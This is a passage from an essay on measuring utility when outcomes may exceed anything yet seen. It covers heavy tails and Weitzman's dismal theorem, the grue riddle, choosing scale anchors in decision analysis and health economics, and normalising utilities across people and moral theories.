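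The theorem does not apply to the median, which a rare outcome barely moves. This favours the quantile rule. The theorem also does not apply when everyone knows the limits in advance. If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, a one-in-1,000 event can change the average by at most 0.001, which is much of the appeal of bounding utility. But the traveller cannot assume limits in advance, because she is trying to find out where they are.

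A weaker restriction can be enough. Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, consider a rare set of outcomes with total probability p. Let b be the amount by which leaving out those outcomes lowers the average, adjusted for the share of cases that remain, and let v be the variance of the remaining outcomes, adjusted in the same way. They require that

b ≤ a·√(p·v)

for every such set with p below some level q. After about 1/p draws the rare outcomes may well not have appeared, and √(p·v) is then roughly the standard error of the average. The condition says that the hidden part of the average is never more than a standard errors.

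If ordinary payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the one-in-1,000 payoff satisfies the condition only when a is at least 6.3, and the one-in-a-million payoff only when a is at least 200. Even rarer payoffs require even larger values of a. A person who assumes a = 10 has therefore ruled out the one-in-a-million payoff. Do and Nguyen's method takes a and q as inputs, and they prove that no learner without those inputs can match its guarantee in every case.

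### What extreme value theory adds

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with outcomes near or beyond the edge of the data. Its central result for this purpose concerns the excess over a high threshold. For a wide class of distributions, the chance that an outcome above the threshold exceeds it by more than y approaches

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the excess and ξ its shape. If ξ is negative, outcomes have a ceiling, at σ/|ξ| above the threshold. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, with a tail index of 1/ξ. The uniform distribution has a ξ of −1, and the Pareto distributions with indices of 1.5 and 1.1 have values of about 0.67 and 0.91. The average excess is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

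The statistician can now estimate two numbers from the largest outcomes in the record and use them to project past it, rather than guess among all possible tails. But the average excess is very sensitive to ξ, and large outcomes are scarce. Suppose 50 outcomes lie above the threshold and the estimate of ξ is 0.67. By the usual large-sample formula, its standard error is (1 + 0.67)/√50, or about 0.24, so a 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.1. The average excess is 1.25σ at the lower end of that interval and infinite at the upper end.

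The theory also assumes that the outcomes come from one stable distribution and that the threshold is high enough for the formula to hold. It shows that the approximation becomes good as the threshold rises, but not how high the threshold must be. A one-in-a-million payoff of 200,000 is far above any threshold that 1,000 ordinary draws would suggest, and a smooth curve fitted to those draws misses it.

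Past economic collapses show how much the threshold can matter. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) collected falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per head fell by more than half in 1.1% of the periods. He fitted a Pareto tail to the ratio of peak to trough and estimated a tail index of 4.22 (standard error 0.16) for falls of at least 15%, but 2.36 (standard error 0.75) for falls of more than 70%. A lower index means a heavier tail, so projecting from the moderate falls, however precisely measured, would have underestimated the severe ones. Nordhaus adds that his standard errors are too small because the periods overlap, and the most extreme stretch of his data consists entirely of observations from Liberia.

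### An unknown scale fattens the tail

So far each distribution has had a fixed scale, such as the uniform distribution's ceiling B. A forecaster usually has to estimate the scale too, and her uncertainty about it gives her forecast a heavier tail than any of the distributions she is considering.

The uniform case shows this most simply. Suppose the traveller is sure that her holidays' utilities spread evenly between 0 and a ceiling B, but doesn't know B. She begins with a prior, meaning a set of initial probabilities, proportional to 1/B. This treats a ceiling between 1 and 2 as no more plausible than one between 10 and 20. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that B exceeds x, after n holidays with a best of M, as (M/x)ⁿ. Averaging over the possible ceilings, she finds that the next holiday exceeds any x above M with probability

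(1/(n + 1)) × (M/x)ⁿ.

When x equals M, this reduces to the record probability 1/(n + 1). Beyond M, her forecast has a Pareto tail with index n, even though she is certain that a ceiling exists. After three holidays, one that broke the record would beat the old best by M/2 on average. After 99, the average margin would be M/98, or about 1% of M, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

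The tail matters if the value at stake grows fast enough along it. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asks how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit in about two centuries. The extra unit is worth more to people who have less. He assumes its worth is proportional to 1/C^η, where C is future consumption relative to today's and η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, people who live on a tenth of today's consumption value the extra unit 100 times as much as people do now.

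Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with a known mean and a known standard deviation s. The average worth of the extra unit is then proportional to e^(η²s²/2), which is finite. Economists use this formula routinely. But if they must learn s from n observations, no finite record rules out a large s. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to 1/s^k, so after n observations the weight on large values of s falls as 1/s^(n+k). To find the average, economists must now multiply e^(η²s²/2) by this weight and add the products over all s. The exponential grows faster than any power of s, so the average is infinite however large n is.

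Weitzman calls the general result the dismal theorem. It holds for many distributions besides the normal, including those with firm limits, because a person who doesn't know a distribution's scale doesn't know where its limits are.

The infinity comes from levels of consumption too low for anyone to live on. With 100 observations whose standard deviation is 0.1, η = 2 and k = 1, the product of probability density and worth begins to rise again only where consumption has fallen to about 10⁻²² of its expected level. Weitzman therefore puts a floor under consumption, based on how much people will pay to reduce a risk of death. If that amount implies that a life is worth 100 years' consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If it implies 1,000 years' consumption, as it might for the survival of civilisation, the floor is 0.1%.

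A floor makes the average finite, but the average then depends on where the floor is. At η = 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times today's value at the higher floor and a million times at the lower one. Enough observations would make any given floor irrelevant, but for any given number of observations, a low enough floor dominates the answer. Weitzman concludes that arbitrary limits remove the infinity but don't solve the problem, since the result still depends on a number that nobody knows well. He restricts this to cases with no natural limit on the damage, which excludes a risk to only one of a person's investments, because she cannot lose more than she put into it.

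### The replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs two strong assumptions, that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero and that the probability of near-zero consumption falls too slowly to compensate. He disputes the first with the example of an asteroid that would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Under Weitzman's utility function, people should pay even if the chance of impact were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, but real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

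Nordhaus cites the record of economic collapses as evidence against the second assumption. He calculates that if the ratio of peak to trough has a tail index of 3, the average becomes infinite only when η is at least 4. Averaging 1/C^η directly gives a threshold of 3, but both thresholds are above the 2 that Weitzman uses. This is fair evidence about ordinary disasters but weaker for severe ones. Nordhaus estimates a tail index of 2.36 for severe disasters, but two standard errors below that is 0.86, and an index that low would make the average infinite at η = 2 on either calculation. The wars and revolutions in his data may also be poor guides to a kind of disaster that has not happened.

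Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about the climate data. Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 published studies of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and estimated about a 1% chance of warming above 10°C. He raised this to 5% to allow for further release of gases from thawing soils, a figure he calls extremely crude. Nordhaus objects that averaging the limits of separate studies exaggerates the uncertainty. If one study has ten observations and another has 10,000, averaging their limits gives a far wider range than pooling the data. Weitzman answers that most of the 22 studies use different models, so they cannot be pooled like samples from a single population. He adds that he would still find a 2% chance disturbing.

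Nordhaus also suggests cutting off the distribution of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide at around 12°C. A simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide over the past 400,000 years gives about 10.8°C per doubling, but this overstates the effect of carbon dioxide because warming also released carbon dioxide. The cutoff is a good example of a limit from outside the statistical record, since it depends on a physical argument about the direction of the regression's error. However, it doesn't limit the harm that warming could cause. Weitzman points out that people know very little about the damage at such temperatures, and a model in which consumption can reach zero at 12°C has the same difficulty as before.

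Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, object to the step from an infinite price to a policy. Even where Weitzman's price applies, they show, society should devote only a finite amount to protection. Suppose that future consumption will be zero with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise equal to today's, that η is 2, and that people can store consumption safely. The first penny they store is infinitely valuable, because it might go to someone with nothing. Once they have stored a fraction a, however, nobody in the future has less than a, and an extra unit is worth at most 1/a². The best a satisfies

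1/(1 − a)² = 0.0001/a² + 0.9999/(1 + a)²,

which gives about 0.029. They should save 3% of their consumption. If the disaster were ten times as likely, they should save about 6%.

Horowitz and Lange's argument is convincing where safe storage is possible. If the protection itself might fail, they say, one has to consider how its returns vary with the need for them. A store that burns down in the same disaster is worth much less. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, takes up the case in which spending changes only the odds of disaster. Suppose that the probability density of a temperature rise T falls as 1/T^g, and that consumption at high temperatures falls as 1/T^γ. Expected utility is then finite only if

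g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

With g and γ both equal to 2, values he takes from published models, η must be below 1.5. With Weitzman's preferred γ of 6.7, η must be below 1.15. If no affordable policy raises g far enough, the infinity applies to total willingness to pay as well as to the first penny.

Millner also traces the heavy tail to Weitzman's prior. Maximum entropy, a different rule for representing ignorance, would give an exponential prior for the scale and remove the power-law tail. In the normal case, though, Weitzman's average would still be infinite, because e^(η²s²/2) grows faster than any exponential prior falls. For the average to be finite, the prior has to fall much faster than that or stop at some largest s, and the record isn't enough to determine which largest s to choose.

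### Goodman's riddle

All these disputes concern which distribution to project from the record. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that the difficulty is more general. An object is "grue" if it is green and we examine it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and we don't. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which conflict about emeralds we don't examine before that date. Hume had asked what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the problem of deciding which resemblances to expect, since the future will resemble the past in some respect whatever happens.

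A utility function raises the same question. The traveller could assign the polar voyage a utility of either 1.25 or 2. The two resulting functions give the same expected utility to every lottery over the three familiar holidays, so choices among those lotteries cannot distinguish them. But suppose the traveller must choose between a 1 in 500 chance of the voyage and a 1 in 300 chance of the mountains, with the hotel otherwise. The mountain lottery has an expected utility of 0.0033, so it is better than the voyage lottery under the first function, which gives the voyage lottery 0.0025, but worse under the second, which gives it 0.004.

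We could ask her which ticket she prefers, and her answer would rule out one of the functions. But she would be judging a voyage she has only imagined, and many functions that agree about the voyage would still differ about outcomes beyond it.

Economists estimate the harm from small temperature rises and extend the curve to large ones. Weitzman observes in his reply to Nordhaus that almost any curve can fit the small rises, and that the curves give enormously different results at high temperatures. For example, if warming reduces consumption to 1/(1 + D) of its level without warming, D could rise with the square of the temperature increase or with its 6.7th power. If both versions of D equal 0.02 at 2.5°C, the resulting losses differ by less than one percentage point at every smaller increase. At 10°C, the square gives a loss of about 24%, and the higher power gives a loss of more than 99%.

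Simplicity can't settle which curve to choose, because which one looks simpler depends on the units. A straight line against money is a curve against the logarithm of money, and vice versa. Goodman made a similar point about colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would define "green" by reference to a date and think it the complicated word. Familiarity does influence which curve people choose. Weitzman thinks economists adopted the squared form because they were used to it and found it easy to interpret, but neither is a reason to trust it at 10°C of warming.

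### Answers to Hume, applied to magnitudes

Some philosophers answer Hume by accepting that the argument for induction is circular. They say people may rely on induction because it has worked well, and that using a rule to support itself is not always vicious. By the same reasoning, the traveller could estimate how far a future holiday might exceed her best so far by looking at the size of each past improvement on an earlier best. This is sensible, but she has few cases. In 99 exchangeable holidays she should expect about four such improvements, and she would need some 33,600 holidays to expect ten. Even someone who accepts induction will find four cases a very small sample.

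A Bayesian starts with probabilities for different hypotheses and revises them as evidence arrives. She doesn't try to prove that the future resembles the past, so Hume's challenge becomes a question about her starting probabilities. This approach often works well for frequencies, because people who start with very different probabilities come to agree as they see more cases. It works less well for magnitudes beyond the record. Suppose she gives even odds that the one-in-1,000 payoff of 200 exists. After 1,000 draws without it, that probability falls from 50% to about 27%, and the payoff's contribution to her expected payoff falls from 0.1 to 0.054. If she instead gives even odds that the one-in-a-million payoff of 200,000 exists, the same draws leave the probability at 49.98% and the contribution at almost exactly 0.1, so her estimate still rests almost entirely on her prior.

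She can base that prior on what she already knows. For example, she may know that her budget caps the quality of her hotels, or that a body can feel only so much pain. Such knowledge can justify a limit on future outcomes, which a thousand more draws would not. The Bayesian method gives her a consistent way to use this knowledge, but it cannot supply a limit if she has no reason to believe in one. Two people who both reason consistently can still end up with very different forecasts.

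In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach offered a pragmatic defence of induction. He conceded that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but argued that if an event's frequency settles down over time, someone who keeps projecting the observed frequency will eventually get close to the long-run frequency. He concluded that we have nothing to lose by trying. The argument partly carries over to averages, because the average of the record also converges to the true average if the true average is finite and the draws are independent.

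How fast the sample average converges depends on the tail. For outcomes with a finite variance, halving the typical error takes four times as much data. For a Pareto tail with an index of 1.5, it takes eight times as much, and for an index of 1.1, about 2,000 times as much. At an index of 1 or below, there is no finite mean to converge to. Bahadur and Savage's theorem shows that, without some restriction on the tail, nobody can tell from the data how close the sample average is to the true mean. Reichenbach's promise concerns the long run, so it gives no assurance to someone deciding today whether to buy a raffle ticket.

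She can, however, find out whether her choice depends on the part of the tail she doesn't know. Nordhaus illustrates this with a rule about how far to build from an earthquake fault. Planners first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and settle on 100 metres. They then repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. If the distance barely changes, they can stop, because the rarer earthquakes make little difference. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the answer depends on the cut-off they choose. The test depends on the model that supplies the rare earthquakes, and if that model leaves out the worst of them, the distance will settle too soon.

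## Choosing the outcomes that mark 0 and 1

The traveller has to assign numbers to her holidays before she knows how good or bad outcomes can get. Her anchors, the outcomes that mark 0 and 1, can come from her current options, from the best and worst outcomes she thinks possible, or from outcomes she knows well. If she only compares lotteries by her own expected utility, every pair of anchors leads to the same choices, because changing the anchors only rescales the numbers. But the anchors still affect how accurately she can judge the numbers, and they can change a decision if someone multiplies the numbers by weights or years, or adds them to another person's.

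### Local, global and familiar anchors

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, distinguishes local scales from global ones. A local scale runs from the worst to the best of the options being considered. A global scale runs from the worst to the best that the person choosing has experienced, hopes for or can imagine. If three televisions cost $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200, their prices score 10, 8.33 and 0 on a local scale from 0 to 10. A buyer who thinks $4,000 deserves a 10 and $6,000 a 0 would score them 4.75, 4.625 and 4, so the $150 price range that spans the whole local scale covers less than a tenth of the global one.

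The difference matters when price is one criterion among several. In another of Monat's examples, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. An Accord costs $200 more than a Cavalier and is better in every other way. The Cavalier is the cheapest of three cars and the worst on the other criteria, so on local scales it scores 10 for price and 0 for everything else, and it wins by 7 points to 3. If the buyer instead uses global scales, with price running from $20,000 to $10,000, fuel economy from 10 to 40 miles per gallon, and performance and style rated out of ten, the Accord wins by 4.76 to 4.17.

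The buyer's mistake is in her weights. She chose 0.7 because price matters a great deal in general, but on the local scale that weight applies to a difference of $200. She should multiply it by 200/10,000, the ratio of the local range to the global one, to get 0.014. If she corrects every weight this way, the Accord wins by the same margin on both scales. In practice, people correct far too little. Monat reports that on an index where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction, the average was 0.34 in each of two studies. He therefore recommends global scales, which let people keep the weights that come naturally.

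Martin and Mazzotta (2018), in *Non-monetary valuation using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, found that switching between local and global scales swapped the top two of four hypothetical land-management plans. They take this to contradict British guidance that the two scales should give the same ranking. But they kept the weights equal throughout, and according to *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making*, the ranking depends on the scoring scale when the weights stay constant. The guidance could be right about people who fully adjust their weights when the scale changes, though Monat's evidence suggests that few people do.

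A global scale is also more stable. Martin and Mazzotta note that analysts can add options later without moving its ends, whereas the ends of a local scale move whenever a new option falls outside its range. But a global scale makes it harder to place the outcomes between its ends precisely. Suppose the traveller sets the hotel at 0 and a dream voyage at 1, and the voyage is a hundred times as far above the hotel as the mountains are. The coast and the mountains are then at 0.006 and 0.01. To place them by standard gamble, she would have to distinguish a 0.6% chance of the voyage from a 1% chance, which few people can do.

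With the hotel at 0 and the mountains at 1, she can judge the coast much more easily, and she can give the voyage a number above 1. The reversed standard gamble offers her the voyage with probability p and the hotel otherwise. If she finds that gamble as good as the mountains, the voyage has a utility of 1/p. When p is near 50%, an error of one percentage point hardly matters. When she answers 1%, the utility is 100, but 0.5% would have given 200 and 1.5% about 67. Outcomes far from the anchors are therefore hard to measure on this scale too, but that imprecision doesn't affect the comparison between the coast and the mountains. For one person's choices, familiar anchors seem the best default. Their drawback is that the scale no longer has ends, so a 1 doesn't mean that nothing could be better.

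### Dead at 0, full health at 1

Health economists compare treatments in quality-adjusted life years. They multiply each year of life by the value of the person's health during that year, with dead at 0 and full health at 1, and add up the results. Unlike the traveller's zero, this one can't be moved freely, because the sum counts only years of life. Ten years at 0.5 come to 5, and six years in full health come to 6. If an economist added 1 to every value and still counted only the years people live, the totals would be 15 and 12, and the order would reverse.

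Many researchers use the time trade-off to value a health state. An interviewer asks someone to imagine ten years in the state, followed by death, and finds the shorter time in full health that the person considers equally good. If the answer is six years, the state's value is 6/10 = 0.6.

Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in certain states, so those states need values below 0. In the version that British researchers used in the 1990s, the interviewer offered a choice between immediate death and a ten-year life with t years in the state followed by 10 − t years in full health. If the person finds the two equally good, the value h of the state satisfies

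t·h + (10 − t) = 0, so h = −(10 − t)/t.

If t is five years, the state scores −1. The shortest t in those interviews was three months, which gives −39. No state can score above 1, so a few such answers can dominate an average. If 39 people give a state 0.5 and one gives it −39, the mean is −0.49. The −39 also depends on the interviewer's step size, since steps of one month would have allowed a score of −119.

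Researchers have limited these values by transforming the negative ones. One transformation replaces −(10 − t)/t with −(10 − t)/10, and another divides by 39:

| Years in the state (t) | Untransformed value | Replaced by −(10 − t)/10 | Divided by 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.026 |
| 2 | −4 | −0.8 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 |

Both transformations keep the order of the answers and stop at about −1, but their values for someone who said five years differ by a factor of nearly twenty. For his British values of 1997, Paul Dolan used the first transformation and put the worst state on the EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, at −0.594. For the American values they published in 2005, James Shaw and colleagues divided by 39 and put it at −0.109. The two studies also differed in their respondents and statistical models, so the transformation may not explain the whole gap.

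Both transformations change only the values below 0, so neither is a rescaling. A person who said five years meant that five years in the state would cancel five in full health. With the state valued at −0.5, the same ten-year life totals 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so an economist would count it as better than immediate death, although the person had called them equal. The defence is that people cannot accurately judge three months of misery against nearly ten good years, so −39 was never a reliable value. That is a good reason to distrust the extreme answers, but it doesn't justify halving the moderate ones.

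A later method puts ten healthy years before the ten years in the state. Respondents say how many years in full health, x, would be as good as all twenty. The value is then (x − 10)/10, which cannot fall below −1. Someone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the state may think it far worse than −1, but would still be recorded at −1. Starting with twenty healthy years would have allowed −2, so the limit again depends on the design of the interview and is not evidence of how bad a state can be.

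Fixing the ends does not settle the values between them either. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2013) analysed interviews in which 51 women valued 22 possible outcomes of prenatal testing, once by standard gamble and once by marking a visual scale. The two methods generally give such different values that Chajewska and Koller treated the answers as separate databases.

### Extinction at 0, the best feasible future at 1

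*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, uses a scale for the whole future of humanity. It sets 0 at near-term extinction, assuming no morally valuable successor replaces us, and 1 at a "best feasible future", which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5, meaning it is better than a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

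Extinction is easy to describe, but nobody has observed anything like the upper anchor, and the score of any other future depends on how good that anchor is. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, happy, free and at peace. They give it an illustrative score of 0.8 on a moral view that puts a fairly low limit on value. On a view that values resources in proportion to the good they do, without limit, they give it 0.0001, because the best feasible future would use most of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. On this view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would score one 20-billionth. If astronomers found twice as many galaxies within reach, that score would halve, although life in the Milky Way would be no worse.

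The choice of percentile matters too. In a simple model from the essay, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the 75th percentile is about 0.034, the 99.9th is about 0.48 and the 99.99th is about 0.64. About 1.6% of futures are mostly great if the 99.9th percentile marks the top of the scale, but only about 0.6% are if the 99.99th does. The choice would matter more if the value of futures had a heavy tail, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think likely for different uses of resources. For a Pareto tail with an index of 1.5, moving from the 99.9th to the 99.99th percentile would divide every other future's score by 4.6.

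*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses this scale to compare ensuring humanity's survival with improving the futures in which it survives. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and the futures in which it survives would be worth 0.1 on average, making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making all of those futures as good as the best feasible one would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. With a 95% chance of survival and an average value of 0.05, the ratio is 361, and with 99% and 0.01 it is 9,801.

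These ratios compare distances to the upper anchor, so they change when it moves. If the best feasible future were only half as far above extinction as MacAskill supposed, the average surviving future would score 0.2 and the ratio would fall from 36 to 16. If it were ten times as far as he supposed, the ratio would be 396. Comparisons between particular projects depend less on the anchor. Making surviving futures 10% better is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by eight percentage points, wherever the upper anchor lies. The anchor affects how much improvement seems possible, but choosing between two projects also requires knowing how much each would achieve.

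MacAskill says that people should assume they have "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures would look like. Using a percentile lets him refer to such a future without describing it, but nobody can run a standard gamble against it in the ordinary way. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that preferring a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to a guaranteed wonderful future is not intuitively obvious. They defend the low scores by argument instead. For example, they say that people reset their expectations whenever they get what they wanted, and so may mistake an attainable future for a nearly perfect one. This is a fair reason to distrust a high score for the common-sense utopia, but it doesn't establish whether the right score is 0.5 or 0.0001.

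### Outcomes nobody can describe or imagine

The best feasible future can at least be defined, but the traveller may also suspect that there are outcomes she has never thought of. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017) extends expected utility to a person in this position. It adds an outcome that stands for "none of the things I can think of", and the person's choices reveal how likely she thinks it is and what utility she gives it.

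Suppose an expedition offers the mountains with a probability of 98% and something unforeseen with a probability of 2%. If she gives the unforeseen a utility of −3, the expedition has an expected utility of 0.98 − 0.06 = 0.92. If she gives it +3, the expected utility is 1.04, and she prefers the expedition to being sure of the mountains. Familiar anchors allow either number, but a scale that runs from the worst to the best outcome on her list allows neither, so anyone who uses one has already assumed that nothing unforeseen could be worse than the hotel. The −3 reflects only her attitude to the unknown, though, and a more hopeful person with the same evidence could choose +3.

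Other outcomes are easy to name but impossible to imagine without having experienced them. L. A. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, argues that having a first child is like this, and compares it to becoming a vampire. She thinks we normally choose between possible lives by imagining what each would be like and preferring the better one. Someone who has never had the experience cannot know what it is like, so she cannot assign it a value this way. The experience may also change what she cares about, making it unclear whether her present or later preferences should count. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by deciding whether they want to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be.

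Richard Pettigrew has replied that not knowing a utility is like not knowing any other fact. The traveller could assign a probability of one half to the voyage having a utility of 1.25 and one half to its having a utility of 2, and use the average, 1.625. Elizabeth Harman argues that a person can learn from people who have had an experience whether it would be good for her, even if she cannot learn what it is like. Paul answers that someone who uses statistics about other people to settle such an intimate choice sets aside her own point of view, and that the statistics may not fit her.

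The replies seem right that the choice can be rational, since people reasonably rely on testimony about surgery they have never had. But the testimony is hard to interpret. Chajewska and Koller mention evidence that people who have lived through an outcome tend to rate it higher than people who only imagine it. Those who only imagine it may be mistaken, or living through it may change the standard people judge by. Averaging different parents' ratings also requires a common unit.

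### Adding utilities across people

Any group that adds up its members' utilities faces the same requirement. The zero–one rule sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, which is called range normalisation. Under relative utilitarianism, the group then chooses the option with the highest total. The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived relative utilitarianism from a set of axioms in 1999.

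Suppose the traveller must choose a holiday with a companion. She rates the hotel 0, the coast 0.6 and the mountains 1. He rates the hotel 0, the mountains 0.7 and the coast 1. She prefers the mountains by 0.4 and he prefers the coast by 0.3, so they go to the mountains. Now both hear of the polar voyage. She would rate it 2 on her old scale, and he would rate it 0.5. Her range has doubled, so the zero–one rule halves all her utilities, and her preference for the mountains shrinks to 0.2. His range has not changed, so he still prefers the coast by 0.3, and they now go there. Yet neither has changed their mind about the coast or the mountains, and neither can afford the voyage.

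The rule is still attractive because it needs only each person's own choices between lotteries, and because nobody can gain influence by rescaling their utilities. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that it is the only way to compare people's utilities if utilities measure strength of preference, according to Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Amartya Sen denied that it was uniquely fair. One could equally well give each person's worst outcome 0 and make that person's utilities for all outcomes add up to 1.

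The traveller could keep her influence by hiding her interest in the voyage. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any method of normalising, not only the zero–one rule, is open to lying and to changes in irrelevant alternatives, unless it makes one party a dictator or sometimes picks an option when another would be better for everyone. A group can reduce the effect of irrelevant alternatives by fixing a long list of outcomes in advance, but it must then decide how extreme those outcomes should be.

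Health economists instead use familiar anchors when they add up people's utilities. They count the step from dead to full health as 1 for everybody, so a new outcome, such as a new kind of holiday, cannot change anyone's influence. But if the range of values differs between people, those who report extreme values have more influence. In the time trade-off, one person's −39 can outweigh the answers of dozens of others.

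The zero–one rule gives each person's utilities the same range. Variance normalisation, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour, instead gives them the same spread by dividing them by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their mean. With three equally weighted holidays, the traveller prefers the mountains by 0.97 standard deviations and her companion prefers the coast by 0.72. If the voyage is then added with a weight of only 1%, her preference falls to 0.92 and his hardly changes, so they still go to the mountains.

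That result depends on the weight given to the voyage. If the voyage counts as much as each of the other holidays, her preference falls to 0.55 and his rises to 0.82, and they go to the coast. If she replaces the coast with ten near-identical resorts, each rated 0.6, her standard deviation falls from 0.41 to 0.21, and her preference for the mountains counts about twice as much. Variance normalisation therefore needs a probability for every outcome. It also fails if utilities have a Pareto tail with an index of 2 or below, because the variance is then infinite.

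### Adding utilities across moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces the same problem. One proposal is to weight each theory's valuation of her options by her confidence in that theory and choose the option with the highest average. Ted Lockhart suggested applying the zero–one rule within each decision, so that the best and worst available options are equally far apart under every theory.

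If she compares only two options at a time, the rule reduces to a vote among the theories, and her preferences can form a cycle. Suppose she has equal confidence in three theories, which rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In any pair, the option a theory ranks higher gets 1 and the other gets 0. A therefore beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two theories to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every method that normalises separately within each decision can produce such cycles. They prefer to normalise once, over all the decisions a person might face, which also allows some decisions to matter more than others under a given theory.

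They give a different objection to equal ranges. Sophie has 99% confidence in a version of utilitarianism whose value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confidence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer at her door asks where her family is. If both theories have a range of 1, lying loses 1 on the absolutist theory, while saving a family of four gains about 4/20,000,000,000 on the utilitarian one. Sophie should then tell the murderer the truth, even if her confidence in absolutism were only one in a hundred million.

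Variance normalisation would usually avoid this. Suppose half of Sophie's possible options break an absolute rule, and the standard deviation of her options on the utilitarian theory is ten lives. Lying is then two standard deviations worse on the absolutist theory, and saving four people is 0.4 standard deviations better on the utilitarian one. Weighted by her confidence in each theory, the loss is 0.02 and the gain is about 0.4, so she should lie.

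Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two general arguments for variance normalisation, both meant to give equally credible theories equal influence. The first treats a theory's valuations of n options as the coordinates of a point in n dimensions. A theory that values all options equally cannot influence a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such point. Equal influence then means equal variance if distance is measured in a straight line, but equal ranges if distance is the largest difference on any single coordinate. They concede that straight-line distance is not obviously correct. The second argument concerns the gain, measured by a theory's own valuations, when a person becomes very slightly more confident in that theory. Only variance normalisation makes this gain equal for all theories.

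Critics can reply that more is at stake according to some theories, and that giving those theories more influence is not unfair. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal influence is relevant to how theories really compare. They recommend it partly to prevent a theory in which someone has almost no confidence from determining her choices just because it assigns enormous stakes to them.

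Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much can depend on the method. They consider three theories in which someone has equal confidence. All three put extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. The first has no limit on value in either direction, gives the common-sense utopia 0.0001 and gives the worst feasible future −1. The second limits both good and bad, and gives 0.8 and −1. The third limits only the good, and gives 0.8 and −10,000. A cautious policy offers a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, with a 5% chance each of the best future and extinction. An ambitious policy offers a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. Their values, averaged over the three theories, are:

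| What the normalisation holds equal | Cautious policy | Ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Distance from the worst to the best future | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Value of whatever pairs of theories seem to agree about | 167 | 1,667 |

Values can be compared only within a row, since each row has its own unit. In the last row, the two theories with no limit on the bad give suffering the same value, and the two that limit the good give a good future the same value. The ambitious policy is worse than extinction in the first row, slightly better than the cautious policy in the second, and ten times as good as the cautious policy in the third. Under variance normalisation, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the cautious policy slightly better.

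They reject any method that relies on the best or worst feasible future, because it would make everyday decisions depend on astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who had fixed the range of every theory would then have had to divide the influence of a theory that sets no limit on value by a billion, which seems absurd in a decision about a few familiar lives.

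Variance normalisation avoids the objection only if the probabilities used to calculate the variance stay fixed when the news arrives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore use a person's "fundamental prior", the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence. They accept that people would often have very little idea how to apply this, and present their proposal as an account of what makes a choice correct rather than a procedure for choosing.

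## Choosing a curve that keeps every outcome between 0 and 1

If the traveller anchors her scale on familiar holidays, the polar voyage gets a number above 1. Someone who wants every outcome to stay below 1, however good it is, can use a curve that keeps rising but never gets there. A simple one is

u(x) = x/(x + k),

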